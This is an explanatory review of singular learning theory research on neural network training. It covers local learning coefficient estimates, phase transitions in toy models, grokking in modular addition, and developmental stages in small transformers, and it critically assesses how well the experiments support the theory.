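The free energy formula predicts the number of examples at which the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The 6-gon's loss is 0.02055 lower per example and its LLC is 1.5 higher, and these two differences alone put the crossing near 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also accounted for the prior, which gives more weight to parameters close to zero. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior gives it less weight, and the predicted crossing moves to 601 examples.

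They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each of several sizes. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. Most of the posterior moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. In a version with five features, it moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, again consistent with the theory.

This is a good match for a formula that becomes exact only as the number of examples grows without limit, but the match depends on the correction for the prior. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's constant terms are not well understood, and assume that the prior accounts for most of the difference. They also advise against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where samples are often far from any known polygon. Very large datasets cause a different problem. In a run with 4,000 examples,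 most sampling chains started at the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, although the 6-gon has lower loss.

For the comparison with ordinary training, Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for 6-gons to dominate the posterior. They started each run near a high-loss 4-gon to make transitions easier to observe. The training loss stayed level for long stretches at values matching known polygons, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. The longest sequence went through two variants of the 4-gon, then the 5-gon, and then the 5⁺-gon. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs made any transition. In a second experiment, 400 runs that started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples also spent most of their time on plateaus at the polygons' loss values.

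No gradient training run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues say it may still happen in training, with a low probability at each step. They also note that two solutions can be too far apart in parameter space, or separated by too high a barrier, for training to move between them.

The reverse mismatch also occurred. Gradient training moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon with only 1,000 examples, but the same formula puts that crossing at about 1,600, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both. The number of examples in the theory therefore cannot simply stand in for the number of training steps, even in a network this small.

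Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever gradient training moves from one solution to another, there is some dataset size at which the posterior makes the same move. If the constant terms are ignored, such a dataset size exists whenever the second solution has lower loss and a higher LLC. Training generally lowers the loss, so the hypothesis is mostly a prediction that the LLC rises at each transition.

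The estimates agreed with that prediction in every observed transition. However, for two transitions between highly degenerate 4-gons, the crossing would occur at dataset sizes so small that Chen and colleagues could not establish whether it exists. The estimator also returned negative values for some of these solutions, though the values were in the right order. The loss is not analytic at the 4-gons, so the theory's assumptions do not hold at the solutions where nearly all the observed transitions began.

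### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

In both the posterior and gradient training, the packing model moves towards lower loss and higher LLC. Modular addition can produce the opposite change. With a modulus of 53, sums wrap around at 53 and there are 2,809 possible addition problems. The network trains on some of them and often learns these almost perfectly while still failing on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen problems rises sharply only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

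A network that has memorised separate answers presumably needs more precisely set parameters than one that has found a general rule. If so, the LLC should fall when the network groks. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), an early attempt to measure this at a hackathon, found that among networks that generalised, the LLC grew in proportion to the modulus. One reader pointed out that the estimated LLC began to rise faster around the onset of generalisation, but that the falling training loss could explain this, and that the onset could not be located from the LLC curve.

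Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran the experiment on a larger scale, training 500 networks with modulus 53 on 40 percent of the sums. For the 168 that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking and combined it with the loss to obtain a free energy. The aim was to test whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates.

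The results give this idea little support, because the fit was weak and its direction is hard to interpret. The equation predicts that the logarithm of the delay rises with the change in free energy, but the measured slope was negative. The paper also defines the change as the earlier value minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, yet describes it as negative. The analogy is loose too, since the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. A repeat with 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

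The study also cannot show whether the LLC distinguishes memorising networks from generalising ones, because it measured LLCs only in runs that grokked. The other 332 runs might have shown similar changes. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada found a lower LLC for a wide network meant to memorise than for a simple model meant to generalise. The two had different architectures, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, but it does show that a low LLC alone is not enough to identify a network that generalises.

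The estimates also seem to be too low. In ordinary polynomials each coefficient is a separate parameter, so the LLC should be half the number of coefficients, but Lakkapragada's estimates were lower. A likely cause is that some coefficients change the loss too little for the sampler to detect. The paper attributes the gap to different polynomials agreeing when the inputs are restricted to an interval, but different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, or on all 500 data points if their degree is below 500.

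### What the LLC does while a network groks

The most direct evidence on timing comes from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, a March 2026 study by Cullen and colleagues. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. In the main experiment, they trained a version with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points and averaged the results. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

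Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak during this delay, then declined as accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The peak is of limited use as a warning of generalisation, because a researcher watching a single run can recognise it only once the decline has begun. The results are also averages over 100 runs, so individual runs may not all have followed this order. The same LLC can occur on both sides of the peak, so a single reading cannot distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one.

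The study also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. The trace moved closely with the LLC until the end of the grokking period and also peaked before generalisation, so the LLC gave no clear advantage over this older measure during the transition. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained in use.

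A different kind of measurement supports the idea that the network becomes simpler. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network's activations represent. The estimate fell sharply when the network began to generalise.

The theoretical evidence that the two solutions have different LLCs is weaker than the evidence from the measured curves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a formula for each solution. With modulus p, a hidden neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Scaling its input weights up and its output weights down in the right proportion leaves the network's output unchanged, so the neuron contributes 3p − 1 effective directions. With K neurons, the LLC of a typical generalising solution is K(3p − 1)/2. For the memorising solution, the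 paper assumes that the input weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights learn, which gives an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

With the values from the main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give the following.

| Solution | LLC from the formula |
|---|---|
| Memorising | Between about 2,780 and 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons in use | 80,896 |

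This is the reverse of the order that the study proposes, in which grokking leads from a higher LLC to a lower one. The mismatch arises partly because the formulas describe different models, since freezing the input weights leaves out every direction in which they could move. Cullen and colleagues allow that a trained network may effectively use fewer neurons than it has, which would lower the second figure. But the network would have to use no more than about a third of its neurons to bring that figure below the top of the memorising range. Their experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows linearly with both the modulus and the number of neurons, but this result covers only one kind of solution and doesn't show whether its LLC is lower than the other's.

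### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Critics complain that researchers in this area use "phase transition" for several different things. A Bayesian phase transition is a jump of the posterior. In what Chen and colleagues call a dynamical transition, gradient training moves the parameters from near one critical point to near another, without stopping near a third. People also use the term loosely for any sharp bend or jump in a training curve.

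| Meaning | Packing model | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of the posterior as data grow | Observed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon | Not tested by the 2025 and 2026 studies |
| Move between critical points during gradient training | Observed among 4-gons, and on to the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon | Plausible, but neither study identified the critical points |
| Sharp change in a curve | Drops in loss, jumps in the LLC | Rise in accuracy on unseen sums |

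A sharp change in a curve is the easiest of the three to find and proves the least. Lowering the learning rate can make the loss drop suddenly even though the network keeps the same kind of solution. Accuracy can jump while the probabilities behind it change gradually, because it depends only on whether the right answer is the most likely one. Levine applies the term to jumps in the estimated LLC and describes the network as moving to a new part of the landscape, but that move is inferred from the jumps. Chen and colleagues could confirm such inferences in the packing model by looking at the arrows.

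Grokking, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective* describes it, does not fit the usual form of a Bayesian phase transition, which requires a trade-off between loss and LLC. If the memorising and generalising solutions have the same training loss and the generalising one has the lower LLC, it also has the lower free energy at every dataset size, ignoring constant terms. The long delay before generalisation must then come from how gradient training moves through the landscape. Cullen and colleagues use the theory to ask which solution is statistically preferred, and treat when the network moves to it as a separate question about training.

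### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient training?

The main theoretical objection to all this work is that its theorems are about Bayesian posteriors, not gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to stages of gradient training is conjectural.

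Joar Skalse, who wrote the widely discussed LessWrong critique *My criticism of singular learning theory*, rejects this objection because gradient descent seems to Skalse similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice that the difference doesn't matter much. Skalse instead disputes the claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse argues that a posterior that favours low LLCs helps only if low-LLC solutions are also simple in the ordinary sense, which depends on how the model turns parameters into functions.

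Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and represents polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the model will favour f(x) = x⁴, which has the lowest LLC because more parameters can change without changing the function. The constant function f(x) = 1 seems the most sensible guess from that data point.

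The example needs a correction. If the true function is x⁴, θ₁ must equal 1 and the four products must equal zero. Each of these five conditions contributes ½ to the LLC, whether it involves one parameter or several, just as u² and u²v² both have an LLC of ½. The total is 5/2, and the same count gives 5/2 for the constant function. The two functions differ only in their multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant at their most degenerate parameters. The model is still biased towards x⁴, but through the slower-growing log log n term. The general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues' blend of a lookup table and the identity function shows a real difference in LLC that goes against ordinary simplicity.

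Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of Chen's co-authors, largely accepted the argument. In Murfet's view, SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet saw SLT's main value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there, naming grokking as an example. Another reply called the polynomial model atypical because its freedoms are much the same everywhere, whereas in a neural network simpler functions tend to create more of them.

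Several SLT researchers took the objection about gradient descent more seriously than Skalse did. Murfet thought the gap between gradient training and Bayesian sampling was probably bigger than Skalse allowed. Vaintrob went further, arguing that one cannot explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition without treating the two as very different. Skalse replied that a memorising solution has some share of the posterior, so sampling would also find it occasionally, and asked whether networks memorise more often than the theory predicts. Lakkapragada's figures show that two thirds of the networks failed to grok in the time allowed. That isn't enough to answer Skalse's question, because nobody calculated the memorising solutions' share of the posterior, and longer training might have changed the result.

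Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, commented that SLT gives a satisfying account of generalisation for Bayesian learners, but that practitioners train differently and mostly want to know other things. Skalse also raised the problem of finite data. Murfet considered this an empirical question and cited the packing model, where the formula worked with a few hundred examples. That is encouraging, but the model has only 18 parameters, and another post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that the errors at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

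The packing model counts against Skalse's view that Bayesian learning and gradient training are nearly interchangeable. They share many solutions, and in both the LLC tends to rise as the loss falls, but gradient training kept stopping at solutions that no longer held much of the posterior probability. These results support using the LLC to compare the solutions that training reaches, but not using the posterior to predict which ones it will reach or when. In modular addition, the LLC can also fall during training, so a researcher cannot assume that new structure always raises it.

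### Attempts to connect the two

Some theorists have tried to derive a connection between gradient descent and Bayesian inference instead of assuming one. Levine points to work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This relates the rules for individual steps but does not guarantee that a training run will end where the posterior is concentrated.

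Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow movement. Under their assumptions, the parameters eventually settle into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to regions training can easily reach. This would help explain why gradient descent often resembles Bayesian sampling and why it can miss solutions like the 6-gon. But the result is local, and it assumes large batches and an LLC that stays roughly constant across the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect the LLC assumption to fail near phase transitions, which are of most interest here.

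Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how parameters move between regions with different LLCs under gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, starting from zero loss. For example, the loss u²v⁴ is zero on two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the LLC is ½ on the line u = 0 and ¼ on the line v = 0. The strip of low loss around the line u = 0 has a width proportional to 1/v², so it widens towards the crossing. Random steps therefore tend to carry the parameters towards the crossing, and this drift grows without limit as they approach. Larsson's calculation suggests that they reach the line v = 0 and then stay on it. In general, the parameters should move through regions with lower and lower LLCs until they reach the most degenerate region accessible without leaving the zero-loss set.

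This resembles the later part of grokking, when the training loss is already close to zero and the LLC falls. It does not describe the packing model's transitions, which lower the loss and raise the LLC. Larsson has not yet proved that the noisy process converges to the proposed motion in the limit of small learning rates, and the noise in ordinary training differs between directions. The theory requires an analytic loss, which Cullen and colleagues' network has because its neurons square their inputs. It also requires a continuous path of zero-loss solutions from the starting point to the more degenerate region, and neither grokking study looked for one between memorising and generalising networks.

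## Two small transformers divided into stages by their degeneracy

Researchers knew the toy networks' solutions in advance and could check the LLC against them. They have no known solutions to check against for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so they must first look for changes in the LLC and then find out what, if anything, changed in the network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with two small transformers, one trained on text and the other on linear regression. They found that changes in the LLC roughly coincided with changes inside the networks. Barez and colleagues call this the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, the study of networks through how they form during training.

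A transformer keeps a vector for each input token, and each layer adds an update to each vector. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight, or attention, to give each earlier token, and copies information from them in those proportions.

### From an LLC curve to a list of stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, mostly every 100 steps for the language model and at 190 points for the regression model. For the language model, this took about 200 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with about six hours for training. They used the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which smoothed the LLC curve without changing its overall shape.

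They then found the stage boundaries as follows.

1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates.
2. Compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
4. Where the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may not quite reach zero. Mark a boundary there if the slope is below a chosen tolerance and smaller than at neighbouring steps.

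A stage boundary can therefore be a peak, a trough or a flat stretch in the LLC curve. By analogy with Bayesian phase transitions, Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau in the LLC as a sign that training has come close to a particular solution, and a stage as the move from one plateau to the next.

Once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance, the procedure needs no further human judgment, and nothing in it is specific to language or regression. Hoogland and colleagues used separate measurements to find what changed in each stage.

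### The language model

The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each and about 3.4 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Because its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, many words are split into several tokens.

| Steps | Change in LLC | What the model learned | Supporting measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
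| 0 to 900 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one | Match with the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900 to 6,500 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on common sequences; effect of removing position information |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −1.6 | Attending to the previous token | Attention on random sequences |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | +8.6 | Continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the text | Attention on random sequences; improvement late in a text |
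| 17,000 to 50,000 | +1.8 | No change found | None |

For the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of consecutive tokens, or bigram, appears in the training data. They compared these counts with the model's predictions at 5,000 positions. The match was closest around step 900, when the average cross-entropy was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. After that, the predictions moved away from the bigram frequencies as the model began to use more of the text.

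Two measurements support the second stage. The model has a learned vector for each position in the text, and setting these vectors to zero made almost no difference before step 900 but increased the loss afterwards. A model needs position information to recognise a phrase, because the order of the tokens matters. The other measurement compares the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model improved much more on the common sequences, so it had not simply become better at using context. For example, it became better at predicting the later pieces of "Linux", which its vocabulary splits into "L", "in" and "ux".

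An induction circuit forms over the next two stages and lets the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier. For example, "Dursley", in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, the model has little basis for predicting "urs" after "D". A head in the first layer then stores the information that the previous token was "D" at the position of "urs". When "D" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability of "urs". After the circuit formed, the model predicted the later pieces of the name much better once the name had already appeared.

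Hoogland and colleagues measured the two halves of the circuit separately on 10,000 random sequences, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token from step 6,500 to step 17,000. Two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token only after step 8,500. Over the same period, the model's loss at the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss at the 50th, which showed that it was using earlier tokens more effectively.

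The connection between these heads began to form earlier. A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output only if it reads from the part of the vector where the first head writes. Researchers can calculate this overlap, called composition, from the weights alone. Composition between the heads that later formed the circuit began to increase during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. This is good evidence that structure can precede behaviour, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had already identified the finished circuit. The LLC rose during this stage, but the model was also learning common phrases, so researchers could not have inferred from the rise alone that the circuit was starting to form.

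The third stage has the weakest support of the four interpreted stages. Attention to the previous token began to rise in some first-layer heads during the second stage and continued to rise through the fourth. The LLC falls by only 1.6, which at the sampler's settings means the average rise in loss around the checkpoint changed by about 0.07. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall, but do not establish this. A single LLC for the whole network cannot show which heads were responsible, and a later study measured the heads of the same model one by one.

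### The regression model

The second transformer has 51,717 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and

y = t · x + noise

The four numbers in t, called the task, are drawn again for each sequence. The model predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs, so it can do well only by inferring t from those pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model does it without changing its parameters.

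| Steps | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | +21.4 | Predictions approach zero regardless of the examples |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | +149 | The model learns to use the examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −12.3 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero; predictions worsen for unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | +3.6 | No change found |

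The regression tasks average out to zero, so zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples. The average squared prediction fell to about 0.1, less than the variance of the noise, shortly after the first stage ended. Both transformers therefore first learned the best prediction they could make without earlier context, which uses bigram frequencies for text and is zero for regression.

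In-context learning appeared during the first half of the second stage. At first the model became better at predictions early in the sequence and worse at later ones. From about step 23,000, its ability to refine predictions with later examples stopped improving, while its early predictions kept improving until the end of training.

The third and fourth stages are more surprising because the LLC fell. The main internal change was in layer normalisation, which rescales a vector and multiplies each component by a learned weight. In the final normalisation, many of the 64 weights shrank to almost zero, so the model's output came to depend on only a few components. During the fourth stage, weights in earlier normalisation layers shrank in the same way, especially just before the first attention heads. Training included no penalty on large weights, which could otherwise have caused the shrinkage.

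While the LLC fell, the model kept improving on typical sequences and on unusually large tasks, but it became worse when the inputs x were much larger than usual. A falling LLC therefore doesn't always accompany the same change in generalisation. In modular addition, the LLC fell as the network became more accurate on unseen sums, but in this model it fell as the model became less robust to large inputs.

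### Why the LLC might fall

The shrinking weights may explain the fall in the LLC. When a normalisation weight is zero, the corresponding component of the vector affects the next layer only through a constant that the normalisation adds. If that constant is also zero, the next layer's weights for this component can take any value without changing the output. Each parameter freed in this way lowers the LLC by ½ if the loss previously curved upward in its direction. The total fall of about 56 in the two stages would correspond to freeing about 113 parameters, but the size of LLC estimates is not reliable enough to take this figure literally.

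Other changes could have had a similar effect. The part of the model that encodes x and y lost most of one dimension. Some attention heads also settled into fixed patterns that gave no attention to certain positions, which leaves the parameters that process those positions unused.

These arguments all require the weights to shrink all the way to zero. A weight of 0.001 still affects the output, so in theory it still contributes to the LLC. A sampler that allows a finite increase in loss may treat such a weight as unused, but Hoogland and colleagues do not know how small a weight has to be for this to happen. They also do not claim that the shrinking explains the whole fall in the LLC.

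As with grokking, the usual Bayesian account does not easily explain a falling LLC, because an ideal Bayesian learner would already have preferred a more degenerate solution that fits equally well. Larsson's proposal that noisy gradient descent drifts towards degenerate solutions seems closer to what happened, but that theory starts from the point where the loss has reached zero, and this model was still improving on typical data. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem.

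### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalues in the regression model to check whether simple measures of curvature showed the same stages. The largest eigenvalues measure curvature in the most steeply curved directions. If these measures showed the same stages, there would be little reason to run a compute-intensive sampler.

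| Steps | LLC | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to about 20,000 | Rises | Rises |
| About 20,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Falls |
| 40,000 to about 120,000 | Falls | Falls |
| From about 120,000 | Falls | Rises |

The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the directions of greatest curvature dominate these measures, while the LLC also depends on how the loss behaves in nearly flat directions. In the modular addition experiments, by contrast, the Hessian trace and the LLC moved together until the end of grokking.

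The sampler used much stronger localization than Lau and colleagues recommend, which can make the LLC estimate depend on how steep the loss is. If the estimate depended only on steepness, the LLC curve should have followed the curvature. The two moved in opposite directions for long periods, which suggests that the estimate was not measuring steepness alone.

It does not show that the LLC is better at finding real changes, because in one case the Hessian may have detected a development that the LLC stages missed. The curvature begins to fall at about step 20,000, close to when the model stops improving at using later examples and its encoding of x and y begins to lose a dimension. The LLC only rises more slowly around this time, so the procedure marks no boundary.

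Hoogland and colleagues add that the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the compute needed for the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. But researchers can estimate the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues without computing the full matrix, which reduces the LLC's advantage.

### How much the stages explain

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different starting parameters and batch orders. In every run, the LLC curves showed the language model's first four stages and all five of the regression model's, so even the small dip in the language model's LLC appears to be real. But most of the evidence about what happened in each stage comes from a single run of each model, so the repeats support the stage boundaries more strongly than the interpretations of the stages.

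Neither model's last stage has an interpretation. In the language model, this stage covers 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the procedure split it into smaller stages in three of the five runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy late in training. In the regression model, the LLC rises by 3.6 during the last stage, but repeated estimates with different random noise typically differ by 4.2. There may have been little to find in these stages, or the measurements may have missed something.

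Conversely, a real change may not produce a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large developments, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to produce separate plateaus. In the regression model, several smaller changes occurred within stages or crossed their boundaries. The normalisation weights in some layers began to change about halfway through the second stage, well before the LLC began to fall. Performance on large inputs worsened mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000, although the third stage began at step 40,000.

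These mismatches matter because the evidence consists of coincidences in time. Hoogland and colleagues tracked many quantities, a few of which would probably change near any boundary. They did not test how well arbitrary boundaries would match the same measurements. Predictions match bigram frequencies most closely at step 900, which is a fairly precise coincidence, but a quantity that rises over tens of thousands of steps is much easier to match with a stage.

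Researchers also cannot infer what a stage means from its number, because the same development can occur at a different place in the sequence of stages. At step 900, a one-layer language model went through the same changes as the two-layer model, from bigrams to position information and common phrases. But this was its second stage boundary, because its LLC had already started to fall at about step 400. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this earlier fall.

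The boundaries also depend on the settings of the procedure. More smoothing can remove a small dip, and widely spaced checkpoints can miss a short stage. Measuring the slope against the training step or its logarithm makes less difference. The slope against the logarithm is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so for a given fitted curve both are zero at the same points. The choice matters where the curve levels off without becoming flat, because whether there is a boundary then depends on the tolerance.

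The data can also affect how easy a stage is to see. Hoogland and colleagues think the small vocabulary may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each pair of tokens occurs more often than it would with a larger vocabulary.

The experiments do not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. The LLC depends on the parameters, so a new circuit can change the LLC even if the LLC does not influence whether the circuit forms. An earlier version of the study was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but the final version of August 2025 replaced "Drives" with "and". It describes the findings as "suggestive evidence" of a link and leaves causation to future work.

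### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

The regression transformer saw a new task in every sequence, so memorising tasks would not have helped. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew the tasks from a fixed set. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sets of between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and one on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each sequence had 16 examples, with eight numbers in each x.

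Such a model can solve the problem in two main ways. The general solution is ridge regression, which works for any task. If X contains the earlier inputs and Y their answers, its estimate of the task is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The specialised solution uses the tasks t₁ to t_M in the training set. It takes their weighted average,

t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−Eₘ / 2σ²)

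where Eₘ is the total squared error of task m on the examples so far. With the noise in these experiments, σ² = 0.125, increasing a task's error by 1 makes its weight about 55 times smaller. This solution is the best possible for tasks in the training set but does poorly on new ones. As the set grows, its predictions approach those of ridge regression, and there is less to gain from specialising.

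To see which solution each network was using, Carroll and colleagues measured its loss on new tasks throughout training.

| Tasks in the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Moves directly to the specialised solution |
| 6 and 8 | Moves partly towards the general solution, then specialises |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches the general solution, then specialises |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches the general solution, then ends between the two |
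| 362 or more | Approaches the general solution and stays there |

The networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks learned to handle new tasks and then lost that ability, the reverse of grokking. The ability peaked at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128, out of 150,000 steps. The later change improved predictions on the training tasks, so tests on those tasks alone would have shown progress while the network was losing its more general ability.

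Carroll and colleagues also looked for this pattern using a method that had no information about either solution. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at each checkpoint, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the general and specialised solutions, and the networks' paths bent towards the general solution before turning away. But the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and the analysis can produce curved paths even from random movement. Carroll and colleagues trust the pattern because the loss on new tasks shows the same turn.

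Carroll and colleagues explain the shift from a simpler general solution to a more accurate specialised one by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy formula. They propose that this shift happens as gradient training proceeds, much as it does in a posterior as data accumulate. More tasks should make the specialised solution more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so the shift should come later.

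In the earlier case, with a loss difference of 0.01 and an LLC difference of 15, the posterior shifted from one solution to the other at about 14,360 examples. Halving the loss difference moves this point to about 31,000, and doubling the LLC difference as well moves it to about 66,600.

Carroll and colleagues tested the account by measuring the loss and LLC of the fully trained networks. As expected, the difference in loss between the two solutions shrank as the number of tasks grew. The LLC of the specialised networks rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of the general solution at about the number of tasks where the temporary general solution began to appear. With few tasks, the specialised solution had a lower loss and a lower LLC than the general one, which would explain why networks trained on few tasks moved to it directly.

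This supports the account, but the measurements have several gaps. Carroll and colleagues could not measure the general solution that a network approached and then left, so they substituted the network trained on unlimited tasks. The LLCs of the specialised solution come from the final checkpoints of the networks trained on few tasks, and the sampler had not fully settled for those checkpoints. These LLCs were expected to keep rising with the number of tasks but stopped rising above 32, perhaps because the networks only approximated the specialised solution.

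The LLC curves during training also give mixed support. For some of the smaller task sets that produced a temporary general solution, the LLC rose sharply around the time the network began to specialise, as the account predicts. With larger sets this rise was weak or absent. A general fall in the LLC at about the same time, similar to the one in the earlier regression model, may have hidden it. A researcher following only the LLC could have missed some of the clearest changes in the networks' behaviour.

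The account has most difficulty with large task sets. Bayesian learning should eventually favour the more accurate solution, however small its advantage, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left the general solution. They may have been too small to represent so many tasks accurately. Consistent with this, smaller networks stopped specialising at slightly lower numbers of tasks. The networks may also have needed more training, or have lost the ability to change after many of their weights shrank. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion, and allow that gradient training may follow different rules from Bayesian learning.

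### Ordering skills with named tasks

Researchers can also study development by choosing in advance which skills to look for. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 short tasks, each with a single correct answer, including copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and doing arithmetic. Of these, 38 are composites, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals.

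Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten public language models, which have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the resulting task order between every pair of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying usually came first, followed by simple changes to letters and words, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks.

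The agreement depends on how one defines when a skill appears. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was close to zero. They argue that the fixed threshold is more meaningful because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. They also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which may have raised the correlation, since tasks too hard for every model add to the agreement but provide no evidence about the order of learning.

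The composite tasks test whether skills build on one another. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involve picking out a first letter, so the models may process that task in an unusual way. Still, the exceptions show that a model need not learn a task in the steps a person would divide it into.

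Liu and colleagues also found signs of this order inside the models. For each task, they extracted a vector from the model's activations while it was answering correctly. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how accuracy on a composite task changed during training, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The predictions were less accurate when based only on the simple tasks. This method uses the network's activations, but it still requires a list of tasks and their correct answers.

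Results on named tasks are easier to interpret than LLC stages. A model that passes the translation test can translate, at least in simple cases, while a rise in the LLC could have many causes. The tasks also allowed comparisons between models with different architectures and training data, which are difficult with LLC estimates. But they cannot detect a skill that nobody thought to test, or a structure that does not yet affect the answers, such as the early connection between the induction heads.

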